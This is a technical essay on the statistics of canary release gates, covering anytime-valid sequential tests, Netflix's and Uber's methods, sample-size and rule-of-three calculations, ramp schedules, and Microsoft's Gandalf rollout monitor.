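A betting game shows why a threshold of 20 remains valid however often the data are checked. A gambler starts with one unit of money. Before each informative pair, the gambler bets half of their current wealth, at even odds, that the canary's order is the one that failed. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the versions are equally reliable, wins and losses are equally likely, so each bet multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average. The game is therefore fair, and no rule for when to quit can make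 it profitable on average.

Eight wins in a row turn one unit into 1.5<sup>8</sup> = 25.6, which is above 20, so the gate blocks the change at the 5% level. Seven wins would give only 17.1. If the gambler loses once, it takes ten wins to pass 20.

Ville's inequality limits how often this happens by luck. If wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

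To see why, imagine 1,000 gamblers who each bring 1 unit to a fair game and quit on reaching 20. On average, the group can't end up with more than the 1,000 units it brought. If more than 50 gamblers reached 20, they alone would hold more than that. So on average, at most 5% of gamblers ever reach 20, however long they play.

The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the test stops. The factors of 1.5 and 0.5 are the same as in Wald's test because a likelihood ratio is the wealth from a particular bet. The mixture corresponds to splitting the initial unit of wealth among many gamblers who bet different stakes, then adding up their wealth. One divided by the wealth, here 1/25.6 = 0.039, is a p-value that remains valid under continuous monitoring.

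A poor choice of stake can't raise the false-alarm rate, but it can make the test useless. A gambler who bets half their wealth each time loses money in the long run unless the canary fails more than about 1.7 times as often as the baseline.

The gate can also bet that a change is sound. The null hypothesis is then that the canary fails at least 1.5 times as often as the baseline. Under this hypothesis, the canary accounts for at least 60% of informative failures, so a bet on a baseline failure can pay 3 to 2 without favouring the gambler. Staking a sixth of the wealth each time multiplies it by 1.25 after a baseline failure and by 0.83 after a canary failure. If the versions are equally reliable, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 150 informative pairs, and the gate promotes the change. If the canary is at least 1.5 times as bad, Ville's inequality limits the chance of promotion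 to 5%. That limit covers one change in one game, so an author who resubmits a rejected change gets another chance of up to 5% if the gate starts again from one unit.

An alarm can also be statistically correct but misleading. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) distinguishes a strong null hypothesis from a weak one, which concerns only the average difference so far. For a canary, the strong null would be that the new version is no worse at any moment. The checkout may really be slower while the shop's price cache is still filling. A bet against the strong null could pass 20 during that time and raise an alarm, even though the new version is faster over the whole hour. The operator has to exclude the warm-up or decide that it matters.

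### The Netflix method

To compare whole distributions of PlayDelay and not only averages, Lindon and colleagues plot the share of plays that have begun within *x* seconds as a curve for each version. They then draw a band around each observed curve, using a result by Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas. After *n* plays the band extends this far above and below the curve, with natural logarithms:

ε<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.85 √( (log log(e*n*) + 0.8 log(1612/α)) / *n* )

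The true curve stays inside the band at every waiting time and every sample size with probability at least 1 − α. The log log term grows with *n* and widens the band just enough to cover the drift that invalidates an ordinary test. Each band uses α/2 because there are two curves.

Let *D*(*x*) be the baseline's share minus the canary's share at *x* seconds, so that a positive *D* means the canary is behind. The operator chooses a tolerance τ for this gap. At any time, the gate does one of three things:

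- It blocks the change if the bands have separated, with the canary's entirely below the baseline's at some waiting time. The gap there is then surely above zero.
- It promotes the change if the upper confidence limit on *D*(*x*) is below τ at every waiting time. Lindon and colleagues call this accepting an approximate null hypothesis.
- Otherwise it collects more data.

At the 5% level with 10,000 plays on each version, each band extends 2.8 percentage points either side of its curve. The gate blocks the change if the canary is behind by more than 5.7 points anywhere. With a tolerance of 10 points, it promotes the change if the largest observed gap is below 4.3 points. Between those values it waits, and because the bands keep narrowing, one of the two conditions must hold by about 13,000 plays per version.

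The approximate acceptance rule limits false promotion. If the canary is truly behind by τ or more at some waiting time, the gate can promote it only if the confidence limits exclude the true gap, and the chance that they ever do so is at most α. This is a non-inferiority test that the operator can run continuously.

The tolerance applies to the share of plays, not to the length of the wait. If a change makes 3% of viewers wait a minute longer, the gap is about 3 points, and a gate with a 10-point tolerance will probably promote the change. The gap would be no larger if those viewers waited an hour. An operator who cares about rare, very long waits needs either a separate metric for them or a much smaller tolerance, which requires much more data.

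Lindon and colleagues report two real canaries, both tested at the 1% significance level. In the first, a change to the client app increased PlayDelay, and the test detected the increase after about 65 seconds. In the second, which had the playback bug mentioned earlier, the test detected the fall in successful play starts after 11.08 seconds. They estimate that the older single-look tests would have taken 30 minutes or more in each case.

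These detection times depend largely on Netflix's traffic, because a sequential test needs enough observations, however long they take to arrive. A shop with 200 orders an hour would need much longer. In both cases, the test was also detecting a bad release. Approving a sound release takes longer than detecting a severe failure, because the bands must become narrow enough to fit within the tolerance.

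### Counting failures when traffic changes

Play starts, crashes and errors reach the monitoring system as a stream of timestamps. In the second Netflix case, the test compared the gaps between successive play starts on the two versions, assuming that each version's gaps come from one unchanging distribution. This assumption is reasonable for a canary that ends in seconds, but Lindon and colleagues expect it to fail in longer ones because viewing changes over the day. They could not say how much this failure would damage the error guarantee.

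Lindon and Malek avoid the problem by ignoring when events happen and asking only which version produces the next one. Let ρ be a version's share of the traffic and *r* its failure rate relative to the other version. The probability that the next failure comes from the canary is

ρ<sub>canary</sub> *r* / (ρ<sub>canary</sub> *r* + ρ<sub>baseline</sub>).

The overall failure rate doesn't affect the canary's expected share of failures, so it can double at lunchtime as long as it doubles for both versions. If the canary has 20% of the traffic and the baseline 80%, an equally reliable canary produces 20% of the failures, and one that fails twice as often produces a third. The mixture test then works as it did for the shop's informative pairs. In a canary at a large streaming company, the test took less than a second to detect a fall in successful play starts caused by a bug that affected about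 60% of devices.

The method still assumes that events are independent, so a single device that repeatedly crashes and restarts could log hundreds of errors and look like a widespread fault. The estimate of *r* also assumes that the ratio stays constant. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) removes this second assumption with an e-process that tests whether the two rates are equal at every moment. The test is certain to detect a difference eventually if the long-run average rates differ, however the rates vary over time.

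Memory leaks break even more of these assumptions. A leaking program uses more and more memory until the device runs out and the program crashes, which takes minutes on some devices and hours on others. At any moment, many devices that will crash have not crashed yet. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, handle this with very few assumptions. They treat the time when each device would crash under each version as fixed but unknown, so the only randomness is in which version each device is assigned. They then estimate how many devices would have crashed by now if all of them had run the canary. If half of the devices get each version, each device that crashes on the canary counts as two. Counting devices instead of crashes also solves the problem of devices that crash repeatedly.

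The errors in the estimated difference do not form a martingale, so the method builds a separate confidence sequence for each version, each at half the overall error rate, and combines the two. In 200 simulated random assignments of 500 users, the combined sequence contained the true difference at all times in 99% of runs, above the guaranteed 95%. In a real canary with a 50/50 split, it detected an increase in out-of-memory crashes almost immediately.

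The paper also simulates a new version that looks better at first because its results arrive sooner, but then falls behind. A confidence sequence describes only the difference so far, so it can't establish that a version that is ahead after ten minutes will be ahead tomorrow. It therefore gives better support for stopping a harmful canary early than for promoting a promising one early.

### Using earlier measurements

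Much of the variation in a metric comes from differences between devices that are unrelated to the new code. A television on a slow connection had a long PlayDelay last week and will have one today. Regression adjustment predicts each device's result from its earlier ones, then compares the versions on the difference between actual and predicted results. Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024) made this method compatible with continuous testing in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference*.

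In a canary with a real change in PlayDelay, measurements before and after the release had a correlation of about 0.7, so adjusting for the earlier measurements removes about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49). In simulations based on the same data, the test stopped after an average of about 4,120 observations with this adjustment and 9,350 without it. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% either way.

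The confidence sequence uses the standard error that ordinary regression software reports and changes only the multiplier. For a single look at the 5% level, the multiplier is 1.96. For continuous looks, it depends on the sample size and on a tuning parameter that sets when the sequence is tightest. It never falls below about 3.0, so continuous testing needs more data than a single look. The guarantee holds only approximately and requires reasonably large samples. Even so, in a deliberately unfavourable simulation, the sequential test raised 38 false alarms in 1,000 runs, compared with 722 for an ordinary test repeated after every observation.

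Adjustment helps only if earlier measurements exist. Netflix has them for most devices, but they don't exist for a shop's first-time customers or a newly started server. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) extends the approach to experiments that change how they assign users as results come in.

### Uber's test

Uber built a rollout system around the mixture form of Wald's test. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, apply it to the difference in means. If *d* is the observed difference, *V* its estimated variance and *v* the variance of the effects that the mixture averages over, the confidence interval at any time is

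*d* ± √( (*V*(*V* + *v*)/*v*) × (2 log(1/α) + log((*V* + *v*)/*V*)) ).

The formula assumes independent observations, but at Uber one rider opens the app many times, and a rider with a bad phone has many bad sessions. Counting those sessions as independent makes *V* too small. A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the data but doesn't correct this variance error. When Zhao and colleagues split a week of real data into two identical groups and tested it every hour, the uncorrected test raised false alarms in more than 5% of trials.

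Their correction, a grouped jackknife, sorts users at random into ten groups, recalculates the metric with each group left out in turn, and estimates the variance from how much the ten results differ. All of a rider's sessions stay in the same group, so the estimate accounts for the correlation between them. This brought the false alarm rate below 5%, and the system needs to store only group totals.

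The system promotes a change to full release if it has raised no alarm by the time the test has enough power to detect a regression of a chosen size. Zhao and colleagues tried this on real data, with an artificial change of about 5% in a session metric and a required power of 90%. The system caught 97% to 99% of the altered versions, after 44 to 58 hours on average, and wrongly stopped 1% to 1.5% of the unaltered ones, depending on how fast the rollout expanded. It was much slower than Netflix's test, partly because it tested hourly and started with 1% of users.

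Uber's rule limits false promotion, but less directly than approximate acceptance does. If power is truly 90%, a regression of the chosen size goes undetected at most 10% of the time. The power figure comes from a formula fitted to simulations, so the limit is only as reliable as that formula and the variance estimate. Under approximate acceptance, the gate promotes a change only if the canary's own data rule out the harm.

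Uber's post *Building Automated Feature Rollouts on Robust Regression Analysis* instead describes the null hypothesis as a difference no larger than a threshold. It estimates that for a metric around 0.8, about 18,000 users are enough to be 90% confident that no regression exceeds 3%. That estimate can't be right if 3% is also the threshold in the null hypothesis, because a regression barely above 3% would almost never raise an alarm, and the absence of an alarm would be very little evidence that no such regression exists. The calculation makes sense if the null hypothesis is no difference, as in the paper by Zhao and colleagues.

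### Planned looks

A group-sequential design, common in drug trials, also corrects for peeking. It fixes a small number of looks in advance and makes each test stricter so that the total error stays at 5%. Spinnaker's suggested canary runs for three hours with an analysis every hour, so it has three looks. If the data accumulate evenly, testing at the same level of about 2.2% at each look would keep the total error at 5%. The multiplier for such a test is 2.29, well below the 3.0 or more of the continuous tests above, so it detects small regressions with less data.

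Lindon and Malek object that group-sequential designs schedule looks by sample size, while engineers want to look at convenient times and can't easily predict traffic. Alpha-spending designs, which tie the error allowance to the amount of data collected, largely answer this. Their other objection, that the design gives no valid way to continue after the last look, is harder to answer. If a canary narrowly misses the promotion limit after three hours, its author will want a fourth, but granting one because the result was close breaks the error guarantee. A confidence sequence allows the extra hour. Lindon and Malek also cite a proof that for every group-sequential test there is a fully sequential one that can stop sooner. The proof does not show that any particular continuous test, such as Netflix's or Uber's, beats a well-planned design with three looks.

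| Method | Compares | Strength | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's bands | Whole distributions | Catches harm anywhere on the curve; has a promotion rule with a stated error | Independent measurements; stable rates when used for counts |
| Lindon and Malek's count test | Which version fails next | Very fast with heavy traffic; unaffected by shared swings in traffic | Independent events |
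| Regression adjustment | Means | Needed less than half the data in Netflix's example | Earlier measurements; large samples |
| Uber's test | Means | Simple to compute; handles repeat users | Correct variance; accurate power formula |
| Group-sequential design | Any standard metric | Most power for small regressions | Looks and final sample size planned in advance |

An operator can run a count test on crashes and failed orders from the first second to catch severe failures, and use a separate non-inferiority test, planned or continuous, to decide on promotion. The total false-promotion risk then depends only on the non-inferiority test, because the count test can only block promotion.

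### Release tools and recent proposals

Commercial tools have adopted the half of this method that detects harm. LaunchDarkly's *Regression detection* describes rollouts that run a sequential test several times a minute once they reach a minimum sample. The tool reports a regression when the whole confidence interval lies on the worse side of zero, then pauses or reverses the rollout. If the interval includes zero, the tool has detected no regression, but to limit false promotion an operator would have to add a tolerance and require the interval to stay within it.

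Sequential tests are also moving to earlier stages, before any customer sees the change. *AdapBench* (2026) applies them to the speed benchmarks that run automatically on new code. It tests a grid of possible mean values by betting against each one. The values not yet rejected form a confidence sequence, and the method reports a change in performance if they all lie beyond a 3% band. The benchmark can then stop early instead of running for a fixed time.

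*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's update to itself should pass offline checks and then a canary whose criteria the operator set beforehand. Under this proposal, anyone who monitors the canary repeatedly must use either a sequential procedure or fixed operational limits, such as a maximum error rate, rather than repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval.

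Other methods are designed to continue testing after release. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes recent sequential tests for AI systems whose inputs change over time. One kind raises an alarm only for changes that make performance worse. An ordinary test for any difference would eventually raise an alarm for harmless changes too, because with enough data it detects even trivial ones.

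## How much traffic a canary needs

A sequential test can stop early when a change is badly broken, but it can't compensate for too little traffic. Before the canary starts, the operator has to work out how many requests it needs and whether the service will get that many in a reasonable time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first choosing the smallest effect that would change the decision, then estimating the variance from a pilot, fixing the two error rates and solving for the sample size.

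### Sample sizes for error rates

Let *p*<sub>b</sub> be the baseline's error rate and *p*<sub>c</sub> the canary's. The number of requests needed on each side, as *AgentAssay* gives it for a single test, is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>b</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>b</sub>) + *p*<sub>c</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>b</sub>)²

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, and for 90% power *z*<sub>β</sub> is 1.28, so the first factor is about 8.56. If errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the second factor is 0.002995 and the denominator is 0.001², which gives about 25,650 requests per side. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 1.8 million per side, because the difference is ten times smaller and the formula squares it.

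| Baseline error rate | Requests per side to detect a doubling | Requests per side to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,530 | 178,000 |
| 0.1% | 25,650 | 1.8 million |
| 0.01% | 257,000 | 18 million |

A more reliable service needs a larger canary, because the test's power depends mostly on the number of failures it records. In every row, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 26 expected failures on the baseline and 51 on the canary. On a service with 1,000 requests a second, a 1% canary can detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in 43 minutes, but it needs 50 hours to detect a 10% rise, to 0.11%.

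The formula also works for a non-inferiority gate if the operator puts the tolerance in the denominator and uses the baseline's error rate for both versions. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a baseline rate of 0.1%, the gate needs about 17,100 requests for each version to have a 90% chance of promoting a harmless change.

Xia and colleagues also give a shortcut for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, which is to divide 16 times the metric's variance by the square of the difference to detect. It works well for small changes in an average, but it underestimates the traffic needed to detect a doubling of a rare error rate, because the canary's variance doubles too. In the example above, the shortcut gives 16,000 requests, while the full formula at the same settings gives 23,500.

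### When nothing fails

If failures are very rare, the operator may not see any. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent requests all succeeding is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, known as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a version fails less than once in 100,000 requests, the operator needs about 300,000 requests without a failure.

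A good version that fails only once in a million requests still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000. The operator can allow for this by planning a longer test. With one failure in *n* requests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is 6.3/*n*, so a test that allows one failure needs about 474,000 requests to support the same limit of one in 100,000. The operator has to fix the length in advance, because almost any version will eventually have a clean run if the gate restarts the count after every failure.

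Medical researchers use the rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Similarly, if the shop's monitoring records only rejected orders, 300,000 orders without a rejection are no evidence that customers paid the right price.

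### The cost of looking continuously

Lindon and colleagues give sample sizes for both a single look and continuous looks at a whole distribution. Suppose Netflix wants to know the gap between the two PlayDelay curves to within 2 percentage points everywhere, with 99% confidence. For a single look, the number of plays per version is

*n* = 2 log(4/α) / *r*²

where *r* is the radius, here 0.02, and α is 0.01. This gives about 30,000. For continuous looks, the operator uses the wider bands of the sequential test and solves 2ε<sub>*n*</sub>(α/2) = *r* numerically, which gives about 92,000. A radius of 2 points suits a tolerance of 4: if the band around the measured gap includes zero everywhere, the true gap can't exceed 4 points.

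When the versions are alike, the continuous test needs at most 92,000 plays per version, about three times the 30,000 needed for a single look. It needs far fewer when one version is clearly worse. For example, if the canary's curve lies 10 points behind the baseline's, the continuous test raises an alarm after about 3,600 plays per version.

Tests that compare only averages need less traffic. Under the power formula Zhao and colleagues use at Uber, a sequential test needs about 50,600 requests per side to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with 90% power. This is about 60% more than a single two-sided test needs at the same 5% level.

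### Requests that carry little information

All these figures assume independent requests, but requests from one customer tend to succeed or fail together. If each customer sends *m* requests and the correlation between them is ρ, the operator needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many requests. With 20 requests per customer and a correlation of 0.05, that nearly doubles the sample, from 25,650 to about 50,000. Uber's jackknife accounts for the correlation by widening the interval, so the canary still needs the extra traffic.

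A small number of machines can limit a canary's sensitivity much more than the amount of traffic does. Suppose the average error rate is 0.1%, but differences in hardware or network make the rate vary between machines with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. With three machines per version, the difference between the two versions' averages has a standard error of at least 0.024 points, however many requests the machines handle. A rise from 0.1% to 0.11% is less than half that standard error. Even with unlimited traffic, the operator would need about 150 machines per version to detect the rise with 90% power.

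Running the canary longer brings back many of the same users. In Microsoft's Dogfood ring, Xia and colleagues found that extending a rollout from 7 to 14 days added only about 20% more users and reduced the smallest detectable change in crashes from 10% to about 8%. They suggest first running two identical versions against each other to learn how many users arrive and how much each metric varies.

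When correlations are too complicated for a formula, an operator can use simulation instead. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) does this for POPROX News, a research platform for news recommendation. The method repeatedly generates artificial user data with a known effect, runs the planned test on the data, and counts how often the test detects the effect.

Small samples also cause false alarms when a gate compares a metric with a fixed threshold without accounting for the metric's random error. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov et al., 2026) describes checks on groups so small that the results crossed their thresholds by chance. Meta lets the owner of a check skip it on the smallest canaries. This prevents those false alarms, but a gate that promotes unless a check fails will then advance the change without testing that metric, so the check has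 to run at a later stage, before most users have the change.

### Harm to a small group

Even a small rise in the overall error rate, from 0.1% to 0.11%, could mean that errors rose from 0.1% to 1.1% for customers with one type of phone, who send 1% of requests. Detecting the overall rise requires 1.8 million requests per side. Comparing only those phones requires about 1,020 of their requests, which the canary collects within about 102,000 total requests.

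The operator doesn't know in advance which group to look at, but can test many. With 50 groups and a Bonferroni correction, the shop needs about 227,000 requests per side, an eighth of what the overall comparison needs. But the canary may miss a rare group completely. A type of phone that sends one request in 10,000 has about an 8% chance of not appearing in 25,650 requests.

The rule of three also applies to each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for age and sex groups in drug trials. If 300,000 requests all succeed and 3,000 of them come from one type of phone, they show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for requests overall, but for that phone they show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

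Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. Xia and colleagues describe a test of a new default view in Word for Android. Engagement rose among the roughly 30% of users who created or edited a document during the test and fell among those who only read. The team redesigned the feature, even though most of the written feedback was positive. However, the new view could have changed who edited documents, in which case editors with the new view would not be comparable to editors with the old one. Grouping users by something fixed before the release, such as device or country, avoids that problem.

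### Ramp schedules

A ramp schedule sets how quickly the new version's share of traffic grows. A larger share provides evidence faster but exposes more customers to a possible fault. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of schedule at Uber:

- A time-based schedule moves through fixed shares at fixed times, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% on successive days, if there has been no alarm.
- A power-based schedule calculates how many users the test needs to detect a chosen regression. If the measured difference is already larger than that, it calculates the smaller number needed to confirm the difference. Each stage also has a maximum size.
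- A risk-based schedule expands as fast as it can while keeping the probability of a set total loss below a limit.

Suppose the shop uses a risk-based schedule and accepts at most a 10% chance of losing more than 100 orders. After the first stage, the shop's best estimate is that the change loses no orders, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders per 100 customers. There is then a 10% chance that the change loses more than 0.64 orders per 100 customers, so up to 15,600 customers in total may receive it. If the best estimate were a loss of 0.5 orders per 100 customers, the limit would fall to about 8,800.

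In their trials on real data, Zhao and colleagues ran each schedule 200 times with the artificial 5% change and 200 times without it:

| Schedule | Hours to detect the altered version | Hours to release the unaltered one | Altered versions that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slower | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, faster | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

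The risk-based schedule was the fastest in both cases and came close to its 10% target. With 200 trials, the gap between 12% and 14% could easily be due to chance, but the faster time-based schedule's higher rate of 22% probably isn't. All the trials reused data from one feature, and Zhao and colleagues note that other settings could change the ranking.

Uber's rule applies the 10% limit separately at each stage, so the chance of exceeding the allowed loss at some point in the rollout can be higher than 10%. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) divides one loss budget and one risk probability among all the stages. With a 5% total risk and five stages, each stage may carry about 1%. The algorithm estimates how much of the budget the change has already used, then calculates the largest next stage that stays within the limit. If it estimates that the budget is gone, it gives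 no users the new version.

Both risk-based methods limit losses during the ramp, but neither shows that the change is good enough to keep. At Uber, the ramp stops at 50% of users, and the last step still depends on the power requirement.

Operators also have to choose how to measure a rollout's progress. Brooker (2022) considers clock time, requests and coverage, and points out that the passage of time alone rarely triggers software problems. Amazon combines time with traffic. In an example quoted in Graphite's *how amazon deploys code*, a stage waits for a period of time and for at least 100 requests to one function. This ensures that the new code has run, but by the rule of three, 100 requests without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%.

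### Services with little traffic

Suppose the shop has 200 orders an hour, of which 0.1% normally fail. If it sends 1% of orders to the canary and 1% to the baseline, it would need almost a year and a half to detect a doubling of the failure rate. If it splits all its orders equally between the two, it would need about 11 days, but half of its customers would use the untested version. Even with an equal split, it would need two years to detect a 10% rise in the failure rate.

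Waiting does harm when the running version is getting worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) studied machine-learning models that lose accuracy as their data change. When the study weighted retraining no more heavily than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the option to roll back, improved results on 11 of 13 data streams. The shop's checkout doesn't decay like that, so a delay does less harm there unless the change fixes a serious fault.

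Paired replay can reduce the sample far more than a longer run can. The operator records real requests, sends each one to both versions and looks only at requests where exactly one version fails. If the change breaks some requests and repairs none, five new failures are enough to reject equal reliability at the 5% level, since equally reliable versions would have a 1 in 32 chance of producing all five on the new version. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least five new failures, the operator needs enough requests to expect eight. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.11% therefore takes about 80,000 recorded requests, compared with 1.8 million per side on live traffic.

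The saving depends on the old failures being repeatable. If they come from random network faults, they will affect the two versions at different times, and most of the saving disappears. Replay also can't safely repeat a real payment, and it doesn't show how customers respond to the change. A replay against a fixed list of prices would miss the shop's cache fault for the same reason the shop's tests did.

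A larger tolerance also shortens the test. If the shop treats any failure rate below 0.6% as acceptable, it can run 1,050 orders on the canary and promote the change if no more than two fail. A version that fails 0.6% of the time has a 5% chance of passing, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 91% chance. The test takes less than 11 hours if the canary gets half of the traffic. However, the gate will usually promote a version that doubles the failure rate.

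A small shop can also have a person examine every failure. At 100 orders an hour on each version, there are normally only two or three failures a day. At this volume, a single error log showing that a cached price differs from the current one is stronger evidence of the fault than any comparison of failure rates. This works only if the reviewer investigates each failure, which takes much more effort than approving the code.

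### A canary with no traffic

*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the skills of robots controlled by language models. A new version of a skill, such as grasping an object, first passes a validator and a replay of earlier work. It then runs as a canary, for 30 seconds in the experiments, while the system counts unsafe actions, calls for recovery and broken contracts (the stated conditions for using a skill). One of the system's automated tests, test_no_traffic_promotes, checks that the system promotes a canary that received no traffic during that time.

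This default is defensible. The earlier checks have supplied some evidence, and an unused canary has harmed nobody. Some skills are rarely needed, so a gate that waited for traffic might never promote updates to them. The system also doesn't allow a second update to a skill while the first is in progress, so a canary stuck without traffic would block even an urgent fix to that skill.

A canary that receives no requests places no upper limit on the failure rate. If a robot uses a skill about once an hour, a 30-second canary will be empty more than 99% of the time, and nearly every change will be promoted by default. The skill's first real use then comes after promotion, when the canary's automatic rollback no longer applies. Even a canary with traffic may show very little. The experiments had five grasping requests per canary, and five clean results only rule out failure rates above 45%.

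By default, the system also rolls back a change if the code that collects the metrics crashes, as it did in all 50 canaries where Qin and colleagues caused a crash. It would promote the change if the same code ran without error but recorded nothing. The system also leaves out events that are waiting for human review, so a canary whose only problems are under review appears to have none. The update request sets the canary's length, so an author who can send that request can choose a length that makes an empty sample likely.

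A safer default is to hold the change until it has handled a minimum number of requests, and to ask a person to decide if they don't arrive by a deadline. A robot's operator could create the traffic by having the robot use the skill under supervision. Promoting a change without traffic is defensible if the earlier checks would have been enough on their own and the system keeps the old version ready during the first real uses. KL and colleagues found that most service owners at Meta never changed the default check they were given, so most of a tool's users will get its default handling of an empty sample.

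## How many bad changes get through

The false-promotion probability is the chance that the gate promotes a given bad change. The operator also needs to know the share of bad promotions, which is the fraction of promoted changes that are bad. That share depends on both the gate and the fraction of submitted changes that are bad. If every submitted change is bad, every promoted change will be bad too, even if the gate passes only 5% of bad changes.

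### From detection rate to bad promotions

Suppose authors submit 1,000 changes, of which 20 are bad. The gate stops 80% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It promotes 4 bad changes and about 970 sound ones, so about 0.4% of promoted changes are bad. If selection by the author cuts detection to 20%, the gate promotes 16 bad changes and the share rises to about 1.6%. Without a gate, the share would be 2%.

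Resubmission alone could cause a drop that large. The shop's faulty cache has a one-in-five chance of passing each canary, so it has a 79% chance of passing at least once in seven tries.

The general rule is simplest in odds, the ratio of bad changes to sound ones:

odds after the gate = odds before the gate × *p* / (1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the false-promotion probability and *q* is the false-rejection probability. In the example, the odds that a change is bad fall from 20/980 before the gate to 20/980 × 0.2/0.99, or about 0.004, after it. When *q* is small, the gate multiplies these odds by roughly *p*, whatever authors submit. A non-inferiority gate caps *p* for changes worse than its tolerance, but it can't cap the share of promotions that are bad.

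| Bad changes per 1,000 | Gate stops | Bad promotions | Share of promotions that are bad | Share of blocked changes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.04% | 14% |
| 20 | 80% | 4 | 0.4% | 62% |
| 20 | 20% | 16 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 100 | 80% | 20 | 2.2% | 90% |

The last column is the gate's precision. The gate's recall is the proportion of bad changes it stops, which is one minus the false-promotion probability. Three rows have 80% recall, but their precision ranges from 14% to 90% because bad changes are more common in some rows than in others. High precision is therefore weak evidence that a gate misses few bad changes.

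The 80% recall is an average across kinds of fault. A gate may stop nearly every crash but hardly any 2% slowdowns, so its recall changes when authors submit a different mix of faults. The number of bad changes that get through also rises with volume. If submissions grow sixfold and nothing else changes, the shop gets 24 bad promotions instead of 4, although the share is still 0.4%.

At Meta, about two code changes in a thousand cause an outage, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026). Because Meta's changes go through tests, review and canaries, this figure is closer to the share of promoted changes that are bad than to the share of submitted changes that are bad. It also leaves out harm too small to count as an outage.

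Meta also uses a language model to score the risk of each change before it enters the shared code. Holding back the riskiest 10% catches just over 40% of the changes that would cause an outage. Out of 100,000 changes, 200 would cause an outage, and holding back 10,000 catches a little over 80 of them. More than 99% of the changes held back would have been harmless, and nearly 120 harmful ones get through with the other 90,000.

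### Gandalf at Microsoft

An early gate with published error counts ran in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe a system that monitored rollouts across Azure and stopped those it judged harmful. More than 300 deployments took place every day, and about 45% of clusters (groups of machines) received several in one day. Gandalf therefore had to work out which update had caused a rise in faults, as well as whether faults had risen at all. It did this in four steps:

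1. It grouped error messages into types of fault and forecast the hourly count of each type from the previous 30 days. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast was an anomaly.
2. For each update, it compared how often the fault occurred after installation with how often it occurred before.
3. It dropped any update that fewer than 80% of the faulty machines had received. It then blamed the remaining update with the highest score, with a discount for older updates.
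4. A classifier trained on past cases decided whether the fault had affected enough clusters, machines and customers to justify stopping the rollout.

The score in the second step is

*S* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> log( (*P*<sub>*i*</sub> − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1) )

*B* is the number of faults in the 72 hours before the update, and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number in window *i* after it. The four windows cover the first hour, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours and all the time since the update, and their weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A window counts only if *P*<sub>*i*</sub> exceeds *B*.

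Suppose a fault occurs 30 times within an hour of update X, and the same machines had received update Y two days earlier. If *B* is 2 for both, all four windows count for X, which scores 15 × log(29/3). Only the last two count for Y, which scores 3 × log(29/3), so Gandalf attributes the fault to X. This is a before-and-after comparison, but because machines receive an update at different times, an unrelated event is unlikely to follow the update on every machine.

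In 2018, Gandalf made decisions on more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage Azure. It raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 bad deployments. These counts give a precision of 37/39 and a recall of 37/(37 + 2), both 94.9%. Li and colleagues report the same precision but a recall of 99.8%. Their recall figure fits the share of approved deployments that were sound, which is one minus the share of bad promotions. If each alarm concerned one deployment, Gandalf approved about 1,160, and all but 2 of those, or 99.8%, were sound.

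The false-promotion probability on these counts is 2/39, or about 5%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 17%.

For software on the machines that run customers' programs, Li and colleagues report 155 critical failures caught, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. The recall figure means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so a bad rollout that did less damage would not count as a miss.

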